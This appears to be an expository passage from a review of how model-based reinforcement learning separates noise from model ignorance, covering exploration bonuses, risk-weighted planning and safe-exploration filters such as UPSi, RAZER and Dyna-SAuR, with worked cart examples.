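Giving the agent a bonus equal to prediction error minus predicted noise worked badly even without noise, possibly because the two kinds of uncertainty were entangled. The predicted noise includes any error in the predicted mean, so subtracting all of it makes the average bonus zero even where more learning would help.

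Hou and colleagues' own bonus, learning progress, avoids estimating the noise. A second network predicts the error that the previous version of the dynamics model would have made, and the bonus is the drop in log error from that version to the current one. When the agent watches a television, the error stops falling once the model has learned the average frame, and the bonus goes to zero. In a test on images of handwritten digits, this took about 150 steps, compared with about 400 for prediction error minus predicted noise. Hou and colleagues call their bonus a monotone indicator of information gain, but their theorem shows only that the two reach zero together and that the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the gain. A larger bonus therefore need not mean a larger gain. In the test with noise, learning progress beat disagreement by less than its own spread across runs.

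Joseph and colleagues added similar distractors to five of their twelve tasks. On three noisy grid mazes, the agents that followed prediction error or novelty almost never found the goal, while Plan2Explore and the new method kept finding it. The researchers call both methods "immune to the distractor by construction" because disagreement vanishes for noise, but this is true only in the limit of unlimited data. In the noisy version of the four-legged robot's maze, Plan2Explore explored less than it had without noise, while the new method kept nearly all its coverage.

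In practice, noise can also affect information gain. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compares exploration bonuses in small worlds, some with obstacles in random places. Information gain worked well in predictable worlds but had trouble in random ones, where its estimate often included noise. A bonus for empowerment, which measures how much control the agent has over what happens next, did better in the random worlds. Combining the two bonuses generally did at least as well as using either alone.

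With some estimators, the bonus may never fade. Charpentier and colleagues cite a proof that dropout's uncertainty estimates don't shrink as data accumulate, and in 2022 they knew of no explicit evidence that ensembles' estimates shrink. The pendulum experiment with OPAX provides some evidence that they do, though only on a small system.

### Two risk weights

An agent that can't collect more data has no reason to seek out uncertainty of either kind. Depeweg and colleagues studied this case in 2018, with a fixed set of recordings from a system already in operation. They wanted a policy with a low expected cost that would also perform on the real system as the model predicted. Their objective, which the agent minimises, is

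$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mathbb{E}[c_t] + \sqrt{\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\mathcal{W}}\left(\mathbb{E}[c_t \mid \mathcal{W}]\right) + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{W}}\left[\mathrm{Var}(c_t \mid \mathcal{W})\right]}\right)$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$. The weight $\beta$ penalises epistemic risk and $\gamma$ penalises noise. Nested sampling supplies both variances, and setting $\beta = \gamma$ gives the usual penalty on the total standard deviation.

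If the cost is the cart's position in metres, the penalties for one step on the two floors are:

| Weights | Smooth floor | Rough floor |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0$ | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| $\beta = 0$, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Because both variances are under one square root, epistemic variance can have little effect on the penalty when the noise term is large. With equal weights, removing all disagreement on the rough floor would lower the penalty by 0.016, compared with 0.14 when noise has zero weight.

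Depeweg and colleagues tried many pairs of weights on two simulators and compared the resulting policies on real average cost and on model bias, the squared gap between predicted and real costs. The first simulator, the industrial benchmark, imitates properties of real industrial systems. Policies that ignored risk had high bias and high cost. Raising $\beta$ reduced the bias but eventually increased the cost. Any penalty on noise made the results worse, so the best trade-off came from $\gamma = 0$.

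In rollouts from a single starting state, predicted and real costs diverged after about 20 steps when there was no risk penalty. With the epistemic penalty ($\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0$), they stayed close, and the real cost was lower. With $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 4$, the costs varied less from run to run, but the bias was slightly higher than with the epistemic penalty.

On the second simulator, a wind turbine, $\gamma = 7.5$ gave the best trade-offs. Depeweg and colleagues explain that in noisy regions wind turbulence strongly affects the turbine's average cost, so avoiding noise also lowers that cost. An agent with one weight for total uncertainty couldn't have matched both results. However, the researchers found the best weights by running the policies on the simulators. An engineer with only the recordings would have to choose $\gamma$ from knowledge of the system.

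A simpler penalty, the distance from each predicted state to the nearest training data, also reduced bias on the industrial benchmark, but at a higher cost.

### Rewarding ignorance and penalising noise

When the agent can still collect data, the sign of the epistemic term changes. Vlastelica and colleagues gave their planner, RAZER, the cost

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left(\mathbb{E}[c_t] + w_A\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}^A_t} - w_E\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}^E_t}\right)$$

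where $\mathrm{Var}^A_t$ and $\mathrm{Var}^E_t$ are the aleatoric and epistemic estimates for step $t$ of a plan with $H$ steps. The weight $w_A$ makes noise costly and $w_E$ makes ignorance attractive. The comparison was with PETS, which samples both kinds of uncertainty but minimises only the average cost.

BridgeMaze is a task designed to study the two uncertainty terms separately. An agent must cross lava by one of three bridges. The top bridge has walls and is the longest, the bottom one has no walls, and the middle one is the shortest but has strong random gusts. PETS reached the goal over the bottom bridge and stopped exploring. With $w_E = 0.05$, RAZER also reached the goal but went on to explore much more of the maze.

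In the test of the noise penalty, both planners used the same model, trained on RAZER's broad data. PETS reached the goal in 58% of 50 runs, because it sometimes tried the middle bridge and the wind blew it off. PETS averages over a few sampled futures, so it can miss a rare gust, whereas RAZER uses the predicted variance directly. RAZER's success rate rose to as much as 96% as $w_A$ increased, but at very large values of $w_A$ it became so cautious that it hardly moved.

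In a version of half-cheetah whose controls become noisy above a certain speed, PETS exceeded that speed and lost its balance. RAZER learned its model from scratch and earned higher rewards sooner. In another test, a robot arm's grip was noisy over part of a table. The arm learned to slide a box through that area and lift it only afterwards, and it dropped the box in fewer than 20% of 100 runs even with considerable noise. For the arm, the researchers replaced the learned ensemble with copies of the true simulator, so the result supports the penalty but doesn't test the noise estimate.

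RAZER can also add a large penalty when the predicted chance of breaking a safety limit is too high, whichever kind of uncertainty is behind it. In another test that used the true simulator, a four-legged robot leaned over a fragile object and almost always avoided it, though its movements were slightly less accurate. The penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out.

Giving the two terms opposite signs makes an incorrect split more harmful. Suppose again that every member predicts a position 30 cm short on the smooth floor and has learned a noise variance of 0.13 m² instead of 0.04. With both weights equal to 1, the planner adds a penalty of 0.36 for going there and no bonus, because the members agree. With the true noise and the true size of the error, the penalty would be 0.20 and the bonus 0.30, so the planner would choose to go. Instead, the agent avoids collecting the recordings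 that could correct the model. Vlastelica and colleagues also warn that when data are scarce, an agent may avoid places whose uncertainty it overestimates.

Kim and colleagues separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty only while the car explores. When the car drives without supervision and no longer updates its model, the controller penalises a variance that mixes both kinds, which had worked poorly as an exploration bonus. On a simulated off-road course, a controller that ignored uncertainty drove the car over large bumps and overturned it. When the controller added a steep extra penalty for uncertainty above a threshold, the car slowed down and went around the largest bump.

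## Staying safe while the model is still learning

A penalty on uncertainty makes a dangerous plan less attractive, but the planner can still choose it if the reward is high enough. Safe exploration is stricter because it requires the agent to respect its constraints throughout learning, including at the start, when its model is worst.

Most methods for this share one argument, which starts from the calibration condition in OPAX's proof. The true average dynamics $f$ must lie within $\beta$ epistemic standard deviations $s$ of the model's mean prediction $\mu$:

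$$|f(x, a) - \mu(x, a)| \le \beta\, s(x, a) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } a$$

The agent takes only actions that would be safe under every function inside this band. New recordings narrow the band and rule out functions, so the agent can take actions that were too risky before.

Suppose the cart stands near a ledge with its motor off, and the agent wants to let it coast for 25 seconds. Its estimated drift is zero. If we allow two standard deviations for the noise plus two for the drift, the cart must start at least $2 + 10/\sqrt{n}$ metres from the ledge after $n$ recordings. The table compares this distance with those an agent would compute if it had the right total variance for one step but treated it all as epistemic or all as aleatoric.

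| Recordings | Correct split | All counted as ignorance | All counted as noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 m | 14.1 m | 2.8 m |
| 4 | 7.0 m | 11.2 m | 2.2 m |
| 100 | 3.0 m | 10.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 10,000 | 2.1 m | 10.0 m | 2.0 m |

With the correct split, the distance falls towards 2 m, the part due to noise, as the agent makes more recordings. An agent that counts noise as epistemic uncertainty never gets below 10 m, however many recordings it makes, because it treats every gust as an error that will repeat for 25 seconds. If it also avoids places where its epistemic estimate exceeds a fixed threshold, it might never enter a noisy part of the room.

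After one recording, an agent that treats epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric noise would let the cart start coasting 2.8 m from the ledge, although the drift could easily carry it 5 m. Given the agent's data, the cart would have a 29% chance of ending up past the ledge, while the margin is meant to keep this chance near 2%. The error shrinks with more recordings, so it is most harmful when the agent starts learning.

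The same mistake can also lead the agent to treat places it has never visited as safe. Suppose all recordings come from the left half of the room, where the drift is 0.1 m per second. Every ensemble member predicts the same drift for the right half, but the actual drift there is 0.3 m per second. Because the members agree, the agent leaves a margin for noise alone. Over ten seconds, two standard deviations of noise come to 1.26 m, but the prediction is off by 2 m. The cart might fall during the first recording that could correct the model.

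### A band with a proof behind it

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) applies the argument in a planner that uses Gaussian process models. The planner predicts a sequence of ellipsoids that contain the system's future states with high probability. Every plan must keep the ellipsoids within the constraints and end in a region where a known backup controller can keep the system safe. If the planner finds no new plan at the next step, it continues with the old one, which already leads to that region.

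The system has measurement noise but no process noise. The ellipsoids the planner uses therefore reflect only epistemic uncertainty and approximation error, with no random future disturbances mixed in. Measurement noise still affects how fast the posterior narrows.

The size of the band depends on $\beta$. For Gaussian processes, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use

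$$\beta = B + \sqrt{2\left(\gamma + 1 + \ln\frac{d}{\delta}\right)}$$

where $B$ limits how complicated the unknown function can be, $\gamma$ is the most information that the recordings could provide, $d$ is the number of state variables and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the band fails. For the cart, take a prior with a standard deviation of 1 m per second for the drift, $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. After 100 recordings, $\beta$ is about 5.0, so the band is 10 cm wide on each side. After 10,000 it is about 5.5, but the band has shrunk to 1.1 cm, because $\beta$ grows much more slowly than $s$ falls.

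This multiplier has to hold for every state and every round of learning at once, so it is larger than the usual two standard deviations. Koller and colleagues called the theoretical value conservative and set $\beta = 2$ in their experiments, which gave up the formal guarantee. In a simulated pendulum experiment that started with 25 recordings, planning four steps ahead collected the most informative data. One-step plans couldn't go far from the safe region, and five-step plans were too cautious because the predicted uncertainty at the end was so large.

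The proof doesn't cover neural ensembles. The deep ensemble that recovered a sixth of the reference variance in Jiménez and colleagues' test would need a band of almost five standard deviations instead of two, and even that band would not cover the error all members share.

A narrower band also doesn't necessarily allow more actions. Its centre moves, so the new band can include functions that the old one excluded. Vignola and colleagues prevent this by keeping only functions that lie inside every band so far. This is valid as long as the true function lies inside all of those bands.

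### A safety filter for ensembles

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filter* (UPSi) applies this reasoning to probabilistic ensembles. A safety filter replaces a proposed action when it can't verify, using the model, that the action keeps the system within its constraints. At each step, UPSi searches for a short plan whose first action is as close as possible to the agent's proposed action. The predicted states must satisfy the constraints, and the plan must end in a region where the system can safely remain. The agent takes the first action, and the filter plans again.

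A further condition keeps the plan where the model is reliable. For each state variable, UPSi divides Infoprop's fused noise variance $\bar\sigma^2$ by the total variance $\bar\sigma^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2$. This ratio is the weight $K$ in Infoprop's update. It is 1 when the members agree perfectly and near 0 when disagreement dominates. The certain set contains the states and actions where the ratio, averaged over the state variables, is at least a threshold $\xi$.

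For the cart with known noise and exact inference, the ratio $K$ after $n$ recordings is $n/(n+1)$, so it reaches a threshold of 0.9 after nine recordings, whether the floor is smooth or rough. The Gaussian formula for mutual information equals $-\frac{1}{2}\ln K$, so the threshold limits disagreement relative to noise, not the possible error itself. At 0.9, the members' predictions could have a standard deviation of 6.7 cm on the smooth floor and 21 cm on the rough one.

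Inside the certain set, UPSi treats disagreement as negligible and predicts reachable sets, which contain every state that the system could reach under bounded noise. For one state variable, the half-width $r$ of the set grows according to

$$r_{t+1} = |F|\, r_t + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\bar\sigma + e$$

where $F$ is how strongly the next state depends on the current one, $\epsilon$ sets the noise bound, and $e$ covers the error from approximating curved dynamics by straight lines. For the cart, $F = 1$ and $e = 0$. With the noise cut off at two standard deviations, the half-width grows by 40 cm per second, to 4 m after ten seconds.

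These sets therefore contain only noise, whereas Koller and colleagues predict sets that contain only ignorance and approximation error. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* proves that the sets contain all possible states of the real system, under these assumptions:

- An initial controller keeps the system in a safe region, and its recordings are enough to make the model certain there.
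- Inside the certain set, Infoprop's two assumptions hold: no member underestimates the noise, and the bias is negligible.
- The dynamics, the noise and the certainty ratio change smoothly, with known limits on how fast.

The filter keeps working as it learns only if the noise estimates also improve with every round and the certain set never shrinks. The proof that a safe plan always exists requires two more assumptions, one about the final region and one about the growth of the predicted sets.

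The researchers say that a suitable starting value for the variance outputs can enforce the condition on noise, and that bias is usually negligible if the networks are large enough. But variance outputs can be far too small on unfamiliar data, as Tolloso and colleagues found, and ensemble members can agree on a wrong prediction in a place with few recordings. The certain set can't exclude such a place because it relies on disagreement between the members.

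### When overestimated noise looks like certainty

Overestimating the noise makes the model look more certain, because the noise variance is in the numerator of UPSi's ratio. It can therefore reduce safety, even though it also enlarges the reachable sets. In the table, disagreement stays at 0.02 m² and only the predicted noise changes.

| Predicted noise variance (m²) | Certainty ratio | Half-width after one step |
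|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.67 | 40 cm |
| 0.13 | 0.87 | 72 cm |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 126 cm |

If the threshold is 0.7, the filter rejects the smooth floor when the model predicts the correct noise variance of 0.04. If every member instead predicts a position 30 cm short and has learned a variance of 0.13 to match its errors, the filter accepts the same floor. The filter therefore lets the agent rely on the less accurate model.

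The larger sets make up for this only if they grow fast enough. The 30 cm error and up to 40 cm of true noise add up to at most 70 cm per step, which the half-width of 72 cm just covers. UPSi's full formula adds the half-widths, so after ten steps its half-width of 7.2 m still covers the maximum error of 7.0 m. A simpler method that adds variances would give a half-width of only 2.3 m after ten steps, which is less than the 3 m prediction error even without noise.

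That simpler method is the one that UPSi's learning experiments used.

Even when the noise estimate is correct, the sets are too small because they ignore uncertainty about the drift. With nine recordings, the cart just reaches the threshold of 0.9. After ten seconds, the noise variance is 0.40 m², and the uncertain drift adds another 0.44 m². The simpler method's interval of two standard deviations would therefore contain the true position about 83% of the time instead of 95%. Planning again at every step limits the harm, but the last chance to brake may come early in the plan.

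Underestimating the noise lowers the ratio. If a training fault drives the predicted noise to almost zero, any disagreement makes the ratio small, and the filter rejects nearly everything. Underestimating both noise and disagreement by a similar factor is dangerous because the reachable sets shrink while the ratio stays about the same.

### UPSi's tests

The developers first checked the full formula on a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it. They trained an ensemble of five on plenty of data, assumed the noise bound and smoothness limits were known, and simulated 100,000 runs from one starting state. All stayed inside the predicted sets.

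*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters* makes several simplifications so that an agent can learn with the filter. It adds variances instead of half-widths, requires only the central predicted path to stay in the certain set, and leaves out a feedback controller that would keep the sets small. It also estimates the final region from earlier successful plans and allows constraint violations at a high penalty when no plan satisfies every constraint. The paper states that these simplifications break the formal guarantees.

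The tests compared UPSi with XMPSC, an earlier filter that also uses an ensemble but doesn't exclude uncertain regions, on a simulated pendulum, cartpole and drone, with eight random seeds each. UPSi reduced constraint violations on all three tasks, more on cartpole and the drone than on the pendulum, and its agents earned about as much reward as agents without a filter. The table shows UPSi's settings and how often each filter failed to find a plan during training.

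| | Pendulum | Cartpole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPSi's certainty threshold | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Share of the predicted Gaussian that UPSi's sets cover | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| Steps without a plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Steps without a plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| UPSi's average solving time, range over seeds | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

In the drone experiment, the sets covered only 40% of the predicted distribution, far short of the theory's requirement that they cover every possible disturbance. The developers chose UPSi's settings by grid search but took XMPSC's from its original paper. On a real machine, a grid search would mean trying settings that fail.

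The tests support the filter as a whole, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from separating noise from disagreement, because UPSi and XMPSC also differ in how they compute the sets and solve the planning problem. UPSi also intervened more often. During evaluation on the drone, it changed between 81% and 100% of the actions, depending on the seed, though many of the changes may have been small.

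Too much caution can make the agent less safe. When the filter finds no plan, the agent follows the last valid one, and if that runs out, it takes its own proposed action unfiltered. An epistemic estimate that includes noise would make the certain set too small and plans harder to find, so the agent could act unfiltered more often.

The method is also far too slow for a real drone, because solving for each decision takes 10 to 26 seconds. The pendulum version could run up to 25 times a second.

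### Probabilities for noise, sets for ignorance

UPSi bounds the noise with a set and requires safety for every disturbance in that set. Other methods average over noise and consider the worst case only for epistemic uncertainty. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao et al., 2022) gives the example of a drone whose mass is between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. Weather data can provide probabilities for the wind, but nobody knows how likely each mass is. The controller therefore has to get the drone safely to its goal with at least a stated probability for every mass in the range.

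Badings and colleagues tested this with almost no wind, to isolate the effect of the unknown mass. When the true mass was at either end of the range, a controller designed for a mass of exactly 1 kg fell short of its stated probability from 6% of the starting states. The controller that allowed for the whole range never fell short. The method covers linear dynamics and takes the range as given, though they suggest combining it with methods that learn the range from data.

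Vignola and colleagues apply a similar division to an agent that learns. An ideal agent would check each policy against every dynamics function in the band and keep only those that are safe under all of them. Nobody can do this exactly for a continuous system, so their method checks a finite number of sampled functions. For each sampled function $f^m$, the policy's expected total cost over an episode must satisfy

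$$J_c(\pi, f^m) \le d_{\max} - \Delta$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the cost limit and $\Delta$ is a margin for the gap between the samples and the true dynamics.

The expected cost averages over noise, but the limit applies to each sampled function separately. Suppose a fall has a cost of 1, the limit is 0.1 and the margin is negligible. A policy that falls in one episode out of ten because of gusts passes, even if it does so under every sampled function. A second policy never falls under nine of ten sampled functions but always falls under the other one. Its average cost is also 0.1, but it fails the check because its cost under that one function is 1. If an agent counted the second policy's risk as noise, it would accept a policy that might fall every time.

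UPSi would reject both policies if its reachable sets included the falls, because it doesn't accept even unlikely falls. Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that limits on expected cost are insufficient in many applications. This is clearest where a single accident destroys the machine. A limit on expected cost makes more sense for harm that adds up gradually, such as wear.

### How many samples are enough?

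The safety proof relies on at least one sampled function being very close to the true one. A policy that is safe under that function with some margin is also safe on the real system. Vignola and colleagues prove that this holds with high probability at every episode if the sampled functions come from a suitable Gaussian process, the noise is Gaussian with a known constant variance, and some starting policy is safe under every function that the prior allows.

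The required margin is

$$\Delta = \frac{\zeta \sqrt{d}\, T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma}$$

where $\zeta$ is how close the best sample must be, $T$ the number of steps, $C_{\max}$ the largest cost per step and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. For a 25-second cart episode with costs of at most 1 per second and a starting policy that stays 0.5 below the limit, $\zeta$ has to be less than 0.16 mm. With the same prior as before, the theory then asks for about 39,000 samples. A second unknown drift of the same kind raises the number to about a billion.

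These are worst-case numbers, and Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. But with fewer samples, the evidence that the policy is safe comes from experiments, not from the theorem.

Overestimating the noise also makes this method less cautious. The margin is inversely proportional to $\sigma$, because strong noise hides small differences between two dynamics functions. If the agent uses a noise variance of 0.13 instead of 0.04, the margin is 45% too small. The posterior band also widens, which may or may not compensate.

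A constraint also makes the agent explore by requiring each policy to pass through states whose epistemic standard deviations add up to at least a threshold. If the policy with the highest reward already meets the threshold, the constraint has no effect. When no safe policy can meet it, the agent stops exploring, and the theory guarantees that its final policy is close to the best one it could have reached safely. If the epistemic estimate included noise, the sum could stay above the threshold, and the agent would then never stop exploring.

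### Tests of the sampling method

In tests with five random seeds, an agent using Gaussian processes learned to swing up a simulated pendulum and a cartpole. It stayed within the cost limit in every episode and reached nearly the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both tasks.

Vignola and colleagues then used a neural ensemble to drive a remote-controlled race car at 60 decisions per second. The car had to reach a goal behind a pile of tyres, and the penalty was the kinetic energy it lost in collisions. The controls and the camera system had delays, so the model received the last five measurements, 45 numbers in all. The agent began with a policy trained on earlier real-world recordings.

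Over three seeds, the agent earned more reward than the starting policy while staying within the cost limit. A version that applied the limit to the ensemble's average cost estimate, instead of to each member's, had higher costs during training. This is good evidence that checking each member helps on real hardware. However, the safety theorem doesn't extend to the ensemble, because nothing ensures that any member is close to the true dynamics.

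The method also assumes fixed-length episodes that end with a reset, so someone has to carry the car back to the start each time. The researchers name limits on individual states, rather than on total cost, as an open problem.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses epistemic uncertainty in two opposite ways. The agent plans optimistically when it looks for useful data, as OPAX does, but assumes the worst when it checks the constraints. As and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe during learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time, provided the model is well calibrated and the dynamics and constraints are sufficiently regular. If the model underestimates its epistemic uncertainty about a region, the agent is less likely to explore it and less cautious there.

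In the theory behind ActSafe, the agent explores first and pursues the task afterwards. Vignola and colleagues compared their own agent on the pendulum with versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes, and their agent reached a good policy sooner. ActSafe also has a practical version for agents that learn from images. Vignola and colleagues point out that practical versions of such methods usually replace the search for the worst plausible dynamics with heuristics, so the original guarantee no longer applies.

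### Learning the filter itself

UPSi solves a planning problem at every step. Dyna-SAuR, the method that Eisele and colleagues used to keep a walking robot from falling, instead trains a second policy to act as the filter. For each state, this policy divides actions into allowed and forbidden. If the agent proposes a forbidden action, the filter substitutes the nearest allowed one.

In Infoprop rollouts, the filter earns a reward of 1 for every safe step on which the model is certain, and a large penalty when the robot fails or enters a region where the model is uncertain. Another term favours filters that forbid as few actions as possible. The agent then collects real data with the filter in place, retrains the model and trains a new filter, which can be less restrictive because the model is now certain over a larger region.

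The filter's estimated value $Q$ also gives a lower bound on the expected number of steps before the first failure or entry into an uncertain region:

$$\mathbb{E}[T_F] \ge \log_\gamma\left(\frac{1 - Q(1 - \gamma)}{2}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $Q$ can't exceed 100, and a value of 90 corresponds to at least 298 steps on average. But the bound holds in the learned model. It applies to the real robot only as far as the model is accurate in the certain region and the estimate of $Q$ is right.

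Dyna-SAuR measures certainty by Infoprop's leftover entropy. With the cart's disagreement fixed at 0.02 m² and 1 cm bins, raising the predicted noise from 0.04 to 0.4 increases the entropy from 5.58 to 5.83 bits. The same overestimate of noise therefore makes the model appear more certain by UPSi's ratio but slightly less certain by Dyna-SAuR's entropy, so two filters that use the same ensemble can allow the agent into different regions.

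Eisele and colleagues tested the method over ten seeds on cartpole and a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables. It had at least a hundred times fewer failures than established safe-learning methods. On cartpole, no run had more than one failure. These counts exclude failures while collecting the initial data, which can come from any controller. Frauenknecht and colleagues state that the method gives no rigorous guarantees, because it learns an approximation from samples.

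On cartpole, the region where the model was certain expanded far enough to reach a goal well outside the initial data. On the walker, this region grew less and control performance stagnated. A filter that keeps the robot out of uncertain regions also prevents it from collecting the data that would make those regions certain, so the certain region can grow only from its edges. Eisele and colleagues suggest active exploration to address this problem in systems with many dimensions.
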